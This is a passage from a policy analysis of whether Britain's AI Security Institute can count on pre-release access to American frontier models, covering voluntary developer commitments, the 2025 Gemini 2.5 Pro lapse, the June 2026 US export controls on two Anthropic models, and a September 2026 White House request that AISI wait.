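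This motive weakens if someone else can do the same work, and CAISI is the obvious candidate. It also weakens when testing threatens to delay a launch. In February 2024, Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Meta were already pressing AISI to say how long its tests would take and what would happen if it found a risk, according to a Financial Times report summarised in The Verge Today's *AI developers want the UK to move faster in testing AI models*. Their concern is natural, since developers have less and less time to spare when a competitor may release something better within weeks.

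Government testing also makes a company's safety claims more believable, but this benefit depends on people knowing which companies cooperate, and the British government will not tell them. In January 2026, a member of Parliament asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had let AISI test their latest models before release. Narayan, the AI minister, replied that the government gives no "running commentary" on which models AISI can use, citing commercial and security sensitivities (Westminster Brief). He gave much the same answer about xAI's chatbot (Parallel Parliament, *Grok*, 2026), and again in March (Parallel Parliament, 2026).

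This discretion may make nervous companies more willing to take part. But it also lets a company turn AISI down without the public finding out, so refusing does little harm to its reputation. To address this problem, Clark's committee asked the government in 2024 to name any developer that had refused access and to publish the reason.

A company that hopes to sell to a government, or to build data centres in its country, also has an obvious reason to help that government's testers. Britain's science ministry chose Anthropic to help build an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's main website, and Anthropic says the project builds on its memorandum. OpenAI's memorandum raises the possibility of the company taking part in Britain's AI Growth Zones. However, none of these documents offers contracts in exchange for access, and Google DeepMind's rules out any advantage in competitive bids.

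But the same companies also want good relations with Washington, and probably value them more. Reuters reports that in the week before CAISI announced its new agreements, the Pentagon arranged for seven AI companies to supply its classified networks. If the two governments disagree, a developer with a large American defence contract is unlikely to side with Britain to protect its work on a website assistant.

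Some observers suspect a more defensive motive. Hersey (2025), in *AI giants are shying from safety pledges and pushing voluntary model testing*, describes the companies' closer ties with testing bodies as part of a wider effort to prevent strict American and British rules. If that is right, developers will cooperate most when they think legislation is possible and cooperation might prevent it. They would have less reason to cooperate if Britain clearly had no intention of legislating.

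### Late or missing access without pressure from Washington

Developers have sometimes fallen short of their voluntary commitments without any known pressure from the US government. The earliest reports date from the spring of 2024, when Politico wrote that AISI had been unable to test some developers' models before release. Clark's committee called this concerning "if true". The science ministry did not answer when Computer Weekly asked whether AISI had tested all the models it expected to. The reports may be accurate, but the public record doesn't show which companies refused or why.

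Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro is a much better documented case. Google made the model available to the public as a "preview" in March 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it had given AISI earlier Gemini models to evaluate, but in April it would not say whether AISI had received this one. A longer safety document at the end of that month mentioned "third-party external testers" without naming them.

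In August, 60 British lawmakers signed an open letter, organised by the campaign group PauseAI, that accused Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The company replied that its models undergo checks by AISI and others and that "Gemini 2.5 is no exception" (Nolan, 2025, *British lawmakers accuse Google DeepMind of ‘breach of trust’*). It also told TIME that it had shared the model with AISI, which was true, but AISI had not received it before the public did.

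Google maintained that it had kept its commitments, and on a literal reading it had a case, because nothing in the Seoul text required it to give AISI the model early. The text better supports the complaint that Google took months to explain who had tested the model. Google could also argue that a preview is not yet a deployment, which is presumably why the letter asked it to define deployment as the moment a model becomes publicly accessible.

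There is no evidence that Washington was involved. A company that had long worked with AISI released a leading model without giving AISI access first. The public learned when AISI had received access only five months later, after an open letter.

The lapse seems to have been temporary. The parliamentary question of January 2026 assumed that Google DeepMind had provided Gemini 3 before its release, and Narayan did not dispute this. eWEEK's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* (2026) reports that in July he told Parliament AISI was getting recent "core" frontier models before deployment from Google DeepMind, Anthropic and OpenAI. He did not name Meta, Microsoft or xAI, although Microsoft and xAI had promised CAISI early testing two months earlier. These companies may have refused AISI, or AISI may not have asked, since it has limited staff and their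 models are rarely the most capable.

Anthropic's record is the best argument for relying on goodwill. Its memorandum promises no access, yet the first Anthropic model that AISI did not get to test before release was Mythos 5.1 in September 2026, according to ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*. By then, the White House was involved.

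## Whether American indifference alone reduces foreign access

Google DeepMind released Gemini 2.5 Pro without prior British testing in March 2025, two months after Donald Trump returned to office and began dismantling his predecessor's AI safety policy. Perhaps the company felt freer to do so because it expected no objection from Washington. If developers share models with foreign institutes mainly because the US government encourages it, foreign access could decline even if the government never orders or asks them to restrict it. AISI's access would then be even less secure than the third premise implies, because it would depend on Washington's active support.

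An *indifferent* US administration neither helps nor hinders foreign testing, a *hostile* one acts to stop or delay it, and a *possessive* one values testing but wants it for itself first. Under a possessive administration, a foreign institute may have to wait even if no American official objects to its work. Joe Biden's administration fit none of these categories because it helped foreign testing. In November 2024 its Commerce and State departments co-hosted the first meeting of the international network of institutes, according to NIST, and the American institute was testing new models jointly with AISI.

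### The policy changes of 2025

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI. CIO Dive reports that he called its requirement that developers submit their safety tests to the US government overly burdensome. The revocation did not directly reduce AISI's access, since sending test results to Washington did not give foreign institutes models to test. Three days later, Trump signed a new order. The Council on Foreign Relations noted that its stated goal was to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance".

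In February 2025 the United States and Britain both refused to sign the joint declaration of an AI summit in Paris, where Vice President JD Vance warned that "excessive regulation" could stifle the industry (Hallam (2025), in *US, UK decline to sign Paris AI summit declaration*). A spokesman for the British prime minister told reporters that the declaration did not sufficiently address national security and said, "This is not about the U.S.", according to PBS. AISI dropped "Safety" from its name the same month. Whatever its motives, Britain gave the new administration little reason to quarrel over AI, so 2025 is mostly a test of how American indifference affects a friendly country.

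The American institute became CAISI in June 2025. In *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (U.S. Department of Commerce, 2025), Lutnick complained that national security had been used as a pretext for "censorship and regulations" for too long. But CAISI kept the institute's main work, including voluntary agreements with developers and tests for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. In January 2026, the House Science Committee (2026) still described it as testing the most advanced American and foreign models.

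Lutnick also told CAISI to guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". This was the closest the administration came to hostility, but it was aimed at regulators. The European AI Office therefore had more reason to worry than AISI, which does not regulate.

The AI Action Plan followed in July. According to the text in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), CAISI was to lead evaluations of frontier models for national security risks, in partnership with developers and other American agencies. The rationale was that American models lead the world, so their dangers show what adversaries will soon have. The section on these evaluations called for the US government to be "at the forefront" and assigned no role to allied institutes, but the plan did not ask developers to make anyone wait for access. It also called for exporting American models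 to every country willing to join "America's AI alliance", which would be harder if allies could not examine them.

In December the international network replaced "AI Safety Institutes" in its name with "Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science". Its members had originally described themselves in their mission statement as technical organisations that aim to "advance AI safety" (International Network of AI Safety Institutes, 2024). The network's new purpose was to improve the science of measuring what models can do. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* attributes the change to the network's long-term priorities and the pace of AI development, although American pressure is an obvious possible reason for dropping the word "safety". Britain became the network's coordinator, and the United States remained a member.

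In 2025 the administration attacked foreign regulation and the language of safety, but it took no known step to stop a foreign institute from testing an American model. In September it announced that it would strengthen the partnership between CAISI and AISI. It is fair to call the administration indifferent to foreign testing, though that may be slightly harsh.

### What happened to access

If AISI's access had depended on American encouragement, it should have shrunk between January 2025 and April 2026. The table lists major American models from that period, including those for which it is unclear whether AISI had access.

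| Model | Release | Did AISI test it before release? | What AISI tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | Yes | Dangers covered by Anthropic's safety policy |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | March 2025 | No, only after the public had it | Not disclosed |
| o3 and o4-mini | April 2025 | Yes | Cyber, chemical and biological abilities, autonomy, early safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | Yes | Catastrophic risks, cyber abilities, autonomy |
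| ChatGPT Agent | July 2025 | Yes | Biological safeguards |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | Yes | Biological safeguards |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | August 2025 | Yes | Safeguards against jailbreaks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | Tested, timing unclear | Alignment |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | Apparently | Not disclosed |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | Yes | Alignment |
| GPT-5.2 | December 2025 | Government would not say | – |
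| Latest xAI and Meta models, January 2026 | Various | Government would not say | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 (restricted) | Yes, in that the public never had it | Cyber abilities |
| GPT-5.5 | Spring 2026 | Tested, timing unclear | Cyber abilities |

Most of the clear cases of foreign access come from developers' system cards, the safety documents they publish with a new model. Anthropic reported that the American institute and its British counterpart, AISI, both tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet before release under voluntary memoranda. Both also tested Claude Opus 4 before release, according to Quartz. OpenAI gave both institutes early versions of o3 and o4-mini as well as the final launch candidates (OpenAI, 2025). AISI had a wider remit than the American institute, which covered only cyber and biological abilities. For Opus 4.5, the evidence is an alignment study of a "pre-release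 snapshot" that AISI published two months before the government declined to tell Parliament which models it could use.

AISI did not lose its access when American encouragement stopped. Its director, Beaumont (2025), reports in *Our 2025 year in review* that by the end of 2025 it had tested more than 30 models since its founding. He presents 2025 as a record year but gives no annual figures, and the total may include models that anyone could download.

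The missed test of Gemini 2.5 Pro is the most likely case of American indifference reducing access. But Google DeepMind apparently returned to early testing for Gemini 3 under the same administration, so Washington's attitude is at most part of the explanation. The first reports that AISI was missing some models date from the spring of 2024, so the Biden administration's helpfulness had not prevented such lapses either.

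Joint work by the two institutes became less visible. NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of Anthropic’s Upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, from November 2024, describes their joint test of the model before its release. They published a similar report on OpenAI's o1 a month later. AISI's list of publications since then includes no other joint report on a pre-release test of an American model.

The institutes kept working together. They tried to break Anthropic's safeguards during 2025 and jointly tested the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026. They also tested several of the same American models, though it is unclear from the system cards whether they did so jointly. The joint reports stopped a month before the change of president, and neither government has explained why. The reason could well be indifference or embarrassment about the word "safety". If so, the public lost more than AISI did, because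 the public now had to rely mainly on developers' summaries.

### What published mentions leave out

A sceptic could object that all this evidence consists of companies mentioning that a test took place. A developer could give AISI a day with the ordinary chatbot and still list the institute as a tester. System cards also list the testers who got access but not those the company turned away.

The worry about depth is reasonable. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on AI risks, OpenAI described how outsiders had tested o3. Their access included versions without filters or refusal training, and the longest continuous access lasted more than two weeks and at most three. Testers needed OpenAI's approval to publish findings from pre-release testing, and OpenAI had the final say over what went into its system card. These answers cover all outside testers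 together, so AISI may have had less time, or a more restricted version, than the private tester with the best access.

The public record is more detailed for some models. The companies' accounts from September 2025 describe access to unprotected versions and internal documents, and Anthropic says its work with the two institutes began with "initial consultations". Access therefore probably deepened at two of the three leading American developers during the year when Washington was said to be neglecting it.

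Refusals are harder to rule out. According to ITPro, Anthropic apparently had not left AISI out before Mythos 5.1. The Next Web's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports* repeats a broader claim from the Financial Times, that this was the first time any developer had kept a major model from AISI before launch. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a counterexample, unless the claim covers only deliberate exclusion. xAI and Meta could have refused access several times in 2025 without any public sign of it.

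The record rules out a general collapse of access in 2025, but not a decline among the developers that disclose least, and it covers little more than a year. Companies may have kept cooperating partly because they expected the US government to become interested in testing again, and a decade of indifference might have weakened that cooperation. Still, their other reasons for working with AISI, such as its expertise and the credibility it lends them, did not depend on the White House.

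### The White House takes an interest

Washington became interested again in the spring of 2026, mainly because of the hacking ability of Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April. The National Security Agency was soon using it to look for weaknesses in US government software, according to The Decoder's *White House briefed Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI on plans*. About a month earlier, the Pentagon had declared Anthropic a "supply chain risk", effectively blacklisting it. Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* reports that by early May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies use the company's new models anyway.

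Officials were also considering an executive order under which the government would examine new models before their release, and they briefed Anthropic, Google and OpenAI on the early plans. Separately, the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director met technology companies and trade groups to discuss the dangers of models like Mythos. The office was working on a framework under which the Pentagon would lead safety testing of AI used by federal, state and local governments. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* notes that many of the ideas under discussion resembled parts of the Biden order that Trump had revoked.

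Mythos was one of several causes. One of Axios's sources said the Pentagon framework predated the model's release. David Sacks, the White House adviser who had led the deregulation, left in March, and the chief of staff and the Treasury secretary took over AI policy. A Pew survey found that about half of Republicans and a similar share of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. But Mythos gave the national security officials a concrete danger to cite. The economic and technology advisers still worried about delaying launches, and a White House official dismissed talk of executive orders as "speculation".

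The plans varied in strictness. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, compared the proposed process to the way the Food and Drug Administration evaluates medicines (Federal News Network, *WH ‘studying’ AI security executive order*, 2026). Other officials wanted the government to have first access without the power to block a release. The order Trump signed in June was voluntary and offered the government what the House Republican Policy Committee (2026) called an "early look" at certain powerful models.

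None of this was hostile to AISI, and the White House was reportedly using the British system as a template. But a government that wants to test new models itself, unlike an indifferent one, has a reason to care who else sees them. The Next Web reports that Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, wrote on LinkedIn that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset. In his view, Washington could see a British-led network of institutes with early access as an attempt to govern American technology from abroad.

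American interest has so far threatened foreign access more than indifference did. During the indifferent period, which lasted about 15 months, there was one well-documented failure to test a major model in advance, with no sign of American involvement. Both of the US government's interruptions came within about five months of the change in spring 2026. The comparison is imperfect because the models were also becoming more dangerous. Mythos might have led any administration to restrict access, even one that had always supported AISI. If so, an institute cannot count on indifference lasting, because the models it most needs to test are also the most likely to draw the US government's interest.

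Even a mild American claim to first access can cut into a foreign institute's testing time, because developers leave little time between finishing a model and launching it. The private tester SecureBio got GPT-6.2 Astra 22 days before its general release. If American agencies had taken the first two weeks of that period and the launch date had stayed fixed, a foreign institute next in line would have had eight days. A strict review like the one Hassett described could leave a foreign institute with more time, provided the institute could test alongside the Americans, because the launch would have to wait for the reviewers.

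## Legal orders: the June 2026 export controls on two Anthropic models

According to the third premise, the US government can stop or delay model sharing by order or by request. It issued an order in June 2026, three days after Anthropic released two new models. *US blocks foreign access to Anthropic’s newest AI models over security risks* (Chow, 2026) calls the order the first export control to target specific AI models.

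### How export law can reach a model on an American server

US export controls cover goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers them through the Export Administration Regulations, under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. If the rules require a licence for an item, a company has to get one before supplying it.

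The rules cover sending an item out of the United States, moving an American item from one foreign country to another, and passing it on within a foreign country. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States, the law treats this as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The rules therefore still apply when a British tester travels to San Francisco. A foreign person is anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident, or any organisation not incorporated in the United States.

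BIS can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by sending it an "is informed" letter. The letter takes effect immediately, without public consultation. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* explains that Commerce has often sent such letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese customers, and that the government does not publish them. A developer could receive one about a foreign institute, and the institute might never see it.

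It is much less clear that using a model remotely counts as an export. When AISI tests a closed model, it sends prompts to the developer's servers and gets answers back. The government could argue that the controlled item is the weights, the answers or the access itself.

The weights fit the law best, because they are the technology. In January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule put model weights under export control, but in May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, saying it would have stifled innovation. A control on weights would not cover someone who only sends prompts. It would mainly affect a developer's own foreign employees, as the law professor Rozenshtein (2026) points out in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*.

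Rozenshtein also considers whether the regulations could cover a model's answers. They define "technology" to include information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and they control some equipment and software for cyber-attacks. A model's instructions for such an attack might count as technology, and the developer clearly does send those to the user. This theory would justify controlling dangerous answers, but it supports a ban on all access only if the developer's safeguards cannot reliably block those answers.

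Access itself is the weakest legal basis for the controls. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS said that using software over the internet, without receiving the underlying technology or source code, is not an export. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the opinions are still on the BIS website. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to extend export controls to remote use, which suggests that existing controls did not already cover it.

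The government can reply that access might eventually give away the technology, because a foreign company can put huge numbers of questions to a model and train its own model on the answers, which is called distillation. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* responds by comparing this to ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct source code from a finished program with a lot of work, yet the regulations do not treat giving a foreigner the program as a deemed export. BIS also said in 2016 that merely potential access to technology does not count as releasing it.

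These theories would affect some kinds of testing more than others. Testing an ordinary chatbot gives an institute little that could count as controlled technology. A version without safeguards might write working attack code, and a copy of the weights would be the clearest export. RUSI's *Gatekeeping the Frontier* argues that outside evaluators will need more access as models become more sophisticated. If so, the access that makes a foreign institute's testing most useful is also the easiest for the US government to restrict by law.

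### The release, the order and the recall

On 9 June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share an underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to the public, while Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and was available only to trusted partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for finding and fixing software flaws. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), AISI, the US government and several private organisations had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, and none had found a universal jailbreak.

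Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power, then found a narrower way past the safeguards. David Sacks, relaying the US government's account, said officials asked Anthropic to fix the weakness or withdraw the model, and that it refused. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* reports that an official also told Axios the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release.

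At 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday, 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. According to the text quoted by News Times (2026), the company would need an individual licence "until further notice" to supply the models to any foreign destination or to any foreign person "wherever located". PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* reports that the letter also threatened prosecution. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it withdrew both models from all users, including Americans.

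The British government spent the weekend asking the White House for an exemption. On Monday, 15 June, Anthropic met Commerce officials and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to negotiate. The Next Web's *Britain lobbied Trump for an exemption from the Anthropic AI ban* reports that a source close to Trump told The Telegraph Britain had "zero chance" of special treatment. On Tuesday, Bloomberg published the letter.

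On 17 June, at the G7 summit in Évian, Emmanuel Macron led talks with political leaders and technology executives about supplying advanced models through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg Government's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). The next day, two Democratic and two Republican members of Congress sent Lutnick 12 questions about the order's legal basis and evidence. On 23 June, an Anthropic customer sued the government.

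On 26 June, a second letter from Lutnick allowed Anthropic to supply Mythos 5 to named organisations, all of them American, but left the restrictions on Fable 5 in place. The same day OpenAI, at the government's request, limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners.

On 30 June a third letter ended the licence requirement for both models, 18 days after it began. Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day.

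### The reason for the order

The first letter cited two legal authorities. One is a section of the 2018 act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a licence when it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. The letter didn't explain the risk, and the government published neither the order nor its reasons at the time.

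Anthropic says the order followed the Amazon report. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the researchers had got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic then gave the same exploit task to eight other models, and all eight succeeded. They included Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's weaker models, and Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that anyone can download.

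Anthropic had an obvious interest in making the problem look small. Sacks considered it much more serious and said the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable. But if the Kimi result is right, the ban cannot have kept this ability from China.

Some reporting suggested that officials were partly worried about a China-linked group that had accessed Mythos and might copy its abilities, which would better explain a ban on foreigners. Tech Policy Press cautions that this account rests on a single source, and Anthropic says the government never raised the issue. According to MLex's *Export limits on Anthropic LLMs a step toward industry standards*, Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in July that the restrictions were based on national security concerns. His statement is compatible with either explanation.

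### Who lost access

| User | Access during the order |
|---|---|
| The public, in the US and abroad | Lost Fable 5 until 1 July |
| Approved American organisations | Could have Mythos 5 from 26 June |
| Some early users of Mythos Preview | Kept the preview |
| ENISA | Cut off |
| AISI | Unclear; it had tested both models before release |
| Asian governments | Covered by the order, with no known exemption |

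The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, lost access while some private companies kept theirs. Constantin (2026), in *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*, reports that two American firms, Dragos and Cisco, could still use Mythos Preview, the older version that Anthropic had given to about 200 organisations. Anthropic had said that the order affected only its two newest models. The EU was offered Mythos in early June, after weeks of negotiations, and lost it days later, according to Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026). ENISA later tested Mythos 5, so it had probably been waiting for the new model and had no access to the older one.

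AISI did better, at least at first. According to Westminster Brief, a British minister told the House of Lords on 16 June that the institute was among "only a handful of organisations" that had both models before their release. The order came too late to disrupt AISI's pre-release work.

The public record does not show whether AISI could still use the models after 12 June. The order had no known exemption for foreign governments, and the organisations exempted on 26 June were all American, so Anthropic would have needed a licence to keep giving AISI access. AISI may have kept access to Mythos Preview, which it had been testing since April.

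If AISI was cut off, it missed a useful round of testing. During the ban, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, found them extraordinarily strong. Anthropic does not mention AISI in its account of this round, although AISI had helped test the original safeguards only weeks earlier.

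There is less evidence about Asia. The order applied to Japan, South Korea and Singapore as it did to Britain, and none of the three is known to have received an exemption. In Singapore's parliament, the opposition member Kenneth Tiong asked how the government would protect access against further American restrictions. In an answer published on 7 July, the ministry said frontier models were helpful for specific uses such as advanced research (MDDI, 2026).

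### Could an order exempt allied institutes?

Commerce could have let Anthropic supply AISI, either by granting a licence or by adding AISI to the annex of its second letter. That letter made a very similar exception for American organisations. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) quotes it as removing the licence requirement for "entities identified in Annex A to this letter and their foreign national employees". More than a hundred companies and some government agencies benefited, according to Zafar (2026), in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access*. The letter also exempted Anthropic's own foreign staff.

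The administration refused Britain's request to exempt British nationals and companies. An official told the New York Post that exempting any country, even a G7 ally, would be "completely illogical", in a report reproduced by Awesome Capital's *Trump officials won’t let G7 access Anthropic’s most advanced AI models* (2026). If the worry was that someone might misuse the models, a whole country is hard to exempt because it contains plenty of people who might. An exemption for a government institute with about a hundred technical staff would be much narrower and so easier to justify. There is no public sign that Britain made a separate request for AISI, so the refusal doesn't show how Washington would have answered one.

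An exemption for institutes would also have been easy to carry out, because Anthropic knew who AISI was even though it couldn't tell which of its millions of users were foreign. The administration might have benefited too, because another team of experts could have checked the repair. Chatham House argues that restricting foreign safety institutes weakens the shared evidence and trust that governments would need in a crisis.

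### What the order cost

Because of the order, Anthropic lost its newest public model for more than two weeks in the first month of its release. The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests from programmers. Anthropic promised the US government earlier access to important new models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside government testers, and a significant amount of computing power. These promises do not extend to foreign institutes and may leave them worse off, since American testers will have more to do before a launch.

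The controls also hurt American customers. In an open letter reported by IAPP, more than 80 cybersecurity leaders, at firms including Nvidia and Adobe, asked the government to drop the controls, which they said had "taken the best models away from defenders". Chatham House warned that unpredictable policy is bad for investors. Foreign customers learned that they could lose access to an American model on a Friday evening, which gives them a reason to look for alternatives. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) argue that export controls cannot stop frontier AI from spreading.

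Nearly all these costs came from the order's breadth. An order that barred Anthropic from supplying one foreign institute would not affect American customers' access and would cost the company very little revenue, so the backlash in June does little to protect AISI from a narrower order. The law may protect it more, because to use the same regulation against AISI alone, BIS would have to find an unacceptable risk that testing in London would help Chinese or Russian military intelligence.

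### Could someone challenge it in court?

The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026) reported that one company, Legion, sued over the order in a federal court in Washington. Legion, a litigation-technology startup with employees in Canada, argued, among other things, that Commerce had exceeded its authority. It dropped the case after Anthropic restored access, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*, so no court ruled on the order.

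Such a challenge would have had a reasonable chance of succeeding. BIS would have had to explain why remote use was an export when its own published opinions suggested otherwise, and why a rule about military intelligence in a few hostile countries justified a licence requirement for Canadians. The regulations also exempt widely disseminated software, although it is debatable whether a model that the public can use but not download qualifies.

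The procedure was another possible weakness. The four members of Congress asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process in the 2018 act (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Kessler later confirmed there had been no interagency review and said the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

Lawyers disagree on how weak the order was. Rozenshtein, who wrote before the letter became public, found the legal framework "at least" plausible on its face. Mayer Brown, which had more information, called a worldwide licence requirement on these grounds unprecedented. Courts tend to defer to the executive on national security, so a government loss was far from certain.

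Even a strong lawsuit may be too slow to help an institute. Legion took 11 days to sue, and the dispute ended a week later. AISI would be an awkward plaintiff because it has no known contract entitling it to new models and its government would rather not sue the United States. It would probably have to rely on a developer or customer to sue. Anthropic obeyed this order and negotiated, although it was already fighting the Pentagon in court over the "supply chain risk" label. Congress could also remove the main legal objection by passing the Remote Access Security Act.

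### Why the controls ended so soon

The harm the ban caused probably helped to shorten it. Rozenshtein thought the government wanted a quick settlement because a long ban on a frontier model could weaken confidence in the whole American AI industry. According to City AM's *Trump to reject UK plea over Anthropic ban*, officials indicated that they were more likely to lift the restrictions for everyone than to exempt Britain.

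Nothing forced the government to end the controls on 30 June. No court had ruled against it, and Congress had only asked questions. The Commerce Department ended the controls after Anthropic had built a new safeguard, and it had already restored access for American organisations while foreign ones waited. It seems more likely that the government chose to end the controls under pressure than that it had reached the limit of its powers.

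Americans lost access to Fable 5 only because Anthropic could not separate them from foreigners at short notice. Developers now have a strong reason to build a way to check nationality. If they do, Americans could keep their access under a similar order, which would then have fewer American opponents and could last longer.

Christakis argues in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was not a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe or other allies. That seems right, since Americans lost the models too. But an institute can lose access even if no one intends it, and 18 days is as long as SecureBio's whole examination of GPT-6.2 Astra took. If the June order had come before Fable 5 launched, and Anthropic had still released the model to Americans on schedule, AISI might have been unable to test it before release.

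Lifting the controls did not restore everyone's access either. The third letter, as quoted in Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026), ended the licence requirement for both models, so from 30 June this order no longer stopped Anthropic from supplying Mythos 5 to foreign organisations. But Anthropic said that day that it was still coordinating with the government on access for its international partners, and ENISA began testing Mythos 5 only in September, according to The Next Web.

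## Requests without legal force: the 17 days when Britain's institute was to wait

The June export controls gave Anthropic no lawful way to keep supplying its foreign users. But the US government simply asked developers for much of what it wanted from them in 2026, and in September it asked them to make AISI wait. The fourth premise is that developers comply with such requests even when no law obliges them to. They had already complied with some over the summer.

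### The summer's requests

The executive order that Trump signed in June told several agencies to set up a voluntary process for testing new models. Developers would give the government a model 30 days before its wider release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* reports that infighting over how restrictive and mandatory the process should be had delayed the order for weeks. The final version promised not to turn the process into a "licensing regime", according to WIRED's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here's Why You Can't Use Them*. Both articles describe an order about the US government's access to new models, and neither mentions a limit on the access a developer may give another government.

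The first request came in late June, before the process existed, when the Office of the National Cyber Director (ONCD) and the White House science office asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 to a small group of government-approved customers. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability.

OpenAI complied but objected publicly. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that this was "not our preferred long term model", and a company blog post said such a process should not become "the long-term default". OpenAI sent the government a list of customers and got feedback on it, but its executives could not say how the White House made its choices. The delay was short. Altman hoped for a wider release a "couple of weeks later", and GPT-5.6 Sol reached the public in July.

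According to Axios's source, OpenAI had been working with the administration on this launch since before the order against Anthropic, so fear of a similar order cannot explain all of its cooperation. But by the time OpenAI confirmed the delay, Anthropic's two best models had been offline for two weeks. WIRED wrote that working with the government on a launch "doesn't seem all that voluntary".

In July the requests reportedly spread to whole programmes. The Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* cites two unnamed sources who told CNBC that the government now had to approve the partners in Anthropic's Project Glasswing and in Daybreak, OpenAI's similar programme for its cyber model. One source said the decisions would go through Gold Eagle, a new White House clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official replied that the government does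 not "provide approvals for AI releases" and that companies take part voluntarily. Both accounts could be true if developers submit their lists voluntarily and then drop any name that officials dislike. OpenAI's executives had described a similar arrangement for GPT-5.6.

A list like this could give the US government a say in whether AISI gets access to a model. When a developer supplies a model only to selected organisations, AISI may need to be one of them.

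The official testing framework might have settled whether American agencies had priority over foreign ones, and for how long. The White House invited companies to review it at the start of August, SiliconANGLE's *White House invites AI companies to review its new AI safety framework* (2026) reports, and finalised it that month. But it had not published the text by 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, so outsiders could not check.

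### September and October

On 24 September Politico reported that ONCD had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with AISI until US agencies had tested them. Its sources were a person familiar with the matter and a senior US official, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). A British official confirmed the story to Bloomberg the next day, according to Stan's *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (2026). Officials of both governments therefore agree that the request existed, although none has said so by name. On 11 October The Telegraph reported that the administration had reversed the decision.

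| Date | Event | Who stands behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 September | Anthropic releases Fable 5.1 to the public and Mythos 5.1 to selected organisations | Anthropic |
| 3 September | OpenAI releases GPT-6 Astra, which AISI has already tested | OpenAI and the British government |
| By 9 September | The Financial Times reports that AISI did not get Mythos 5.1 before launch | AISI's director later acknowledged the lack of access |
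| 22 September | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna | The companies |
| 24 September | Politico reports the White House request | Unnamed sources, including a senior US official |
| 25 September | Bloomberg reports a confirmation | An unnamed British official |
| 11 October | The Telegraph reports the reversal | No American official on the record |

The 17 days are the gap between two newspaper stories. Neither government has disclosed when ONCD made or withdrew the request.

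### Did Anthropic act before the request?

Anthropic left AISI out of the Mythos 5.1 launch 23 days before Politico's story, so its decision came before the request became public. It is harder to establish whether the decision came before the request was made.

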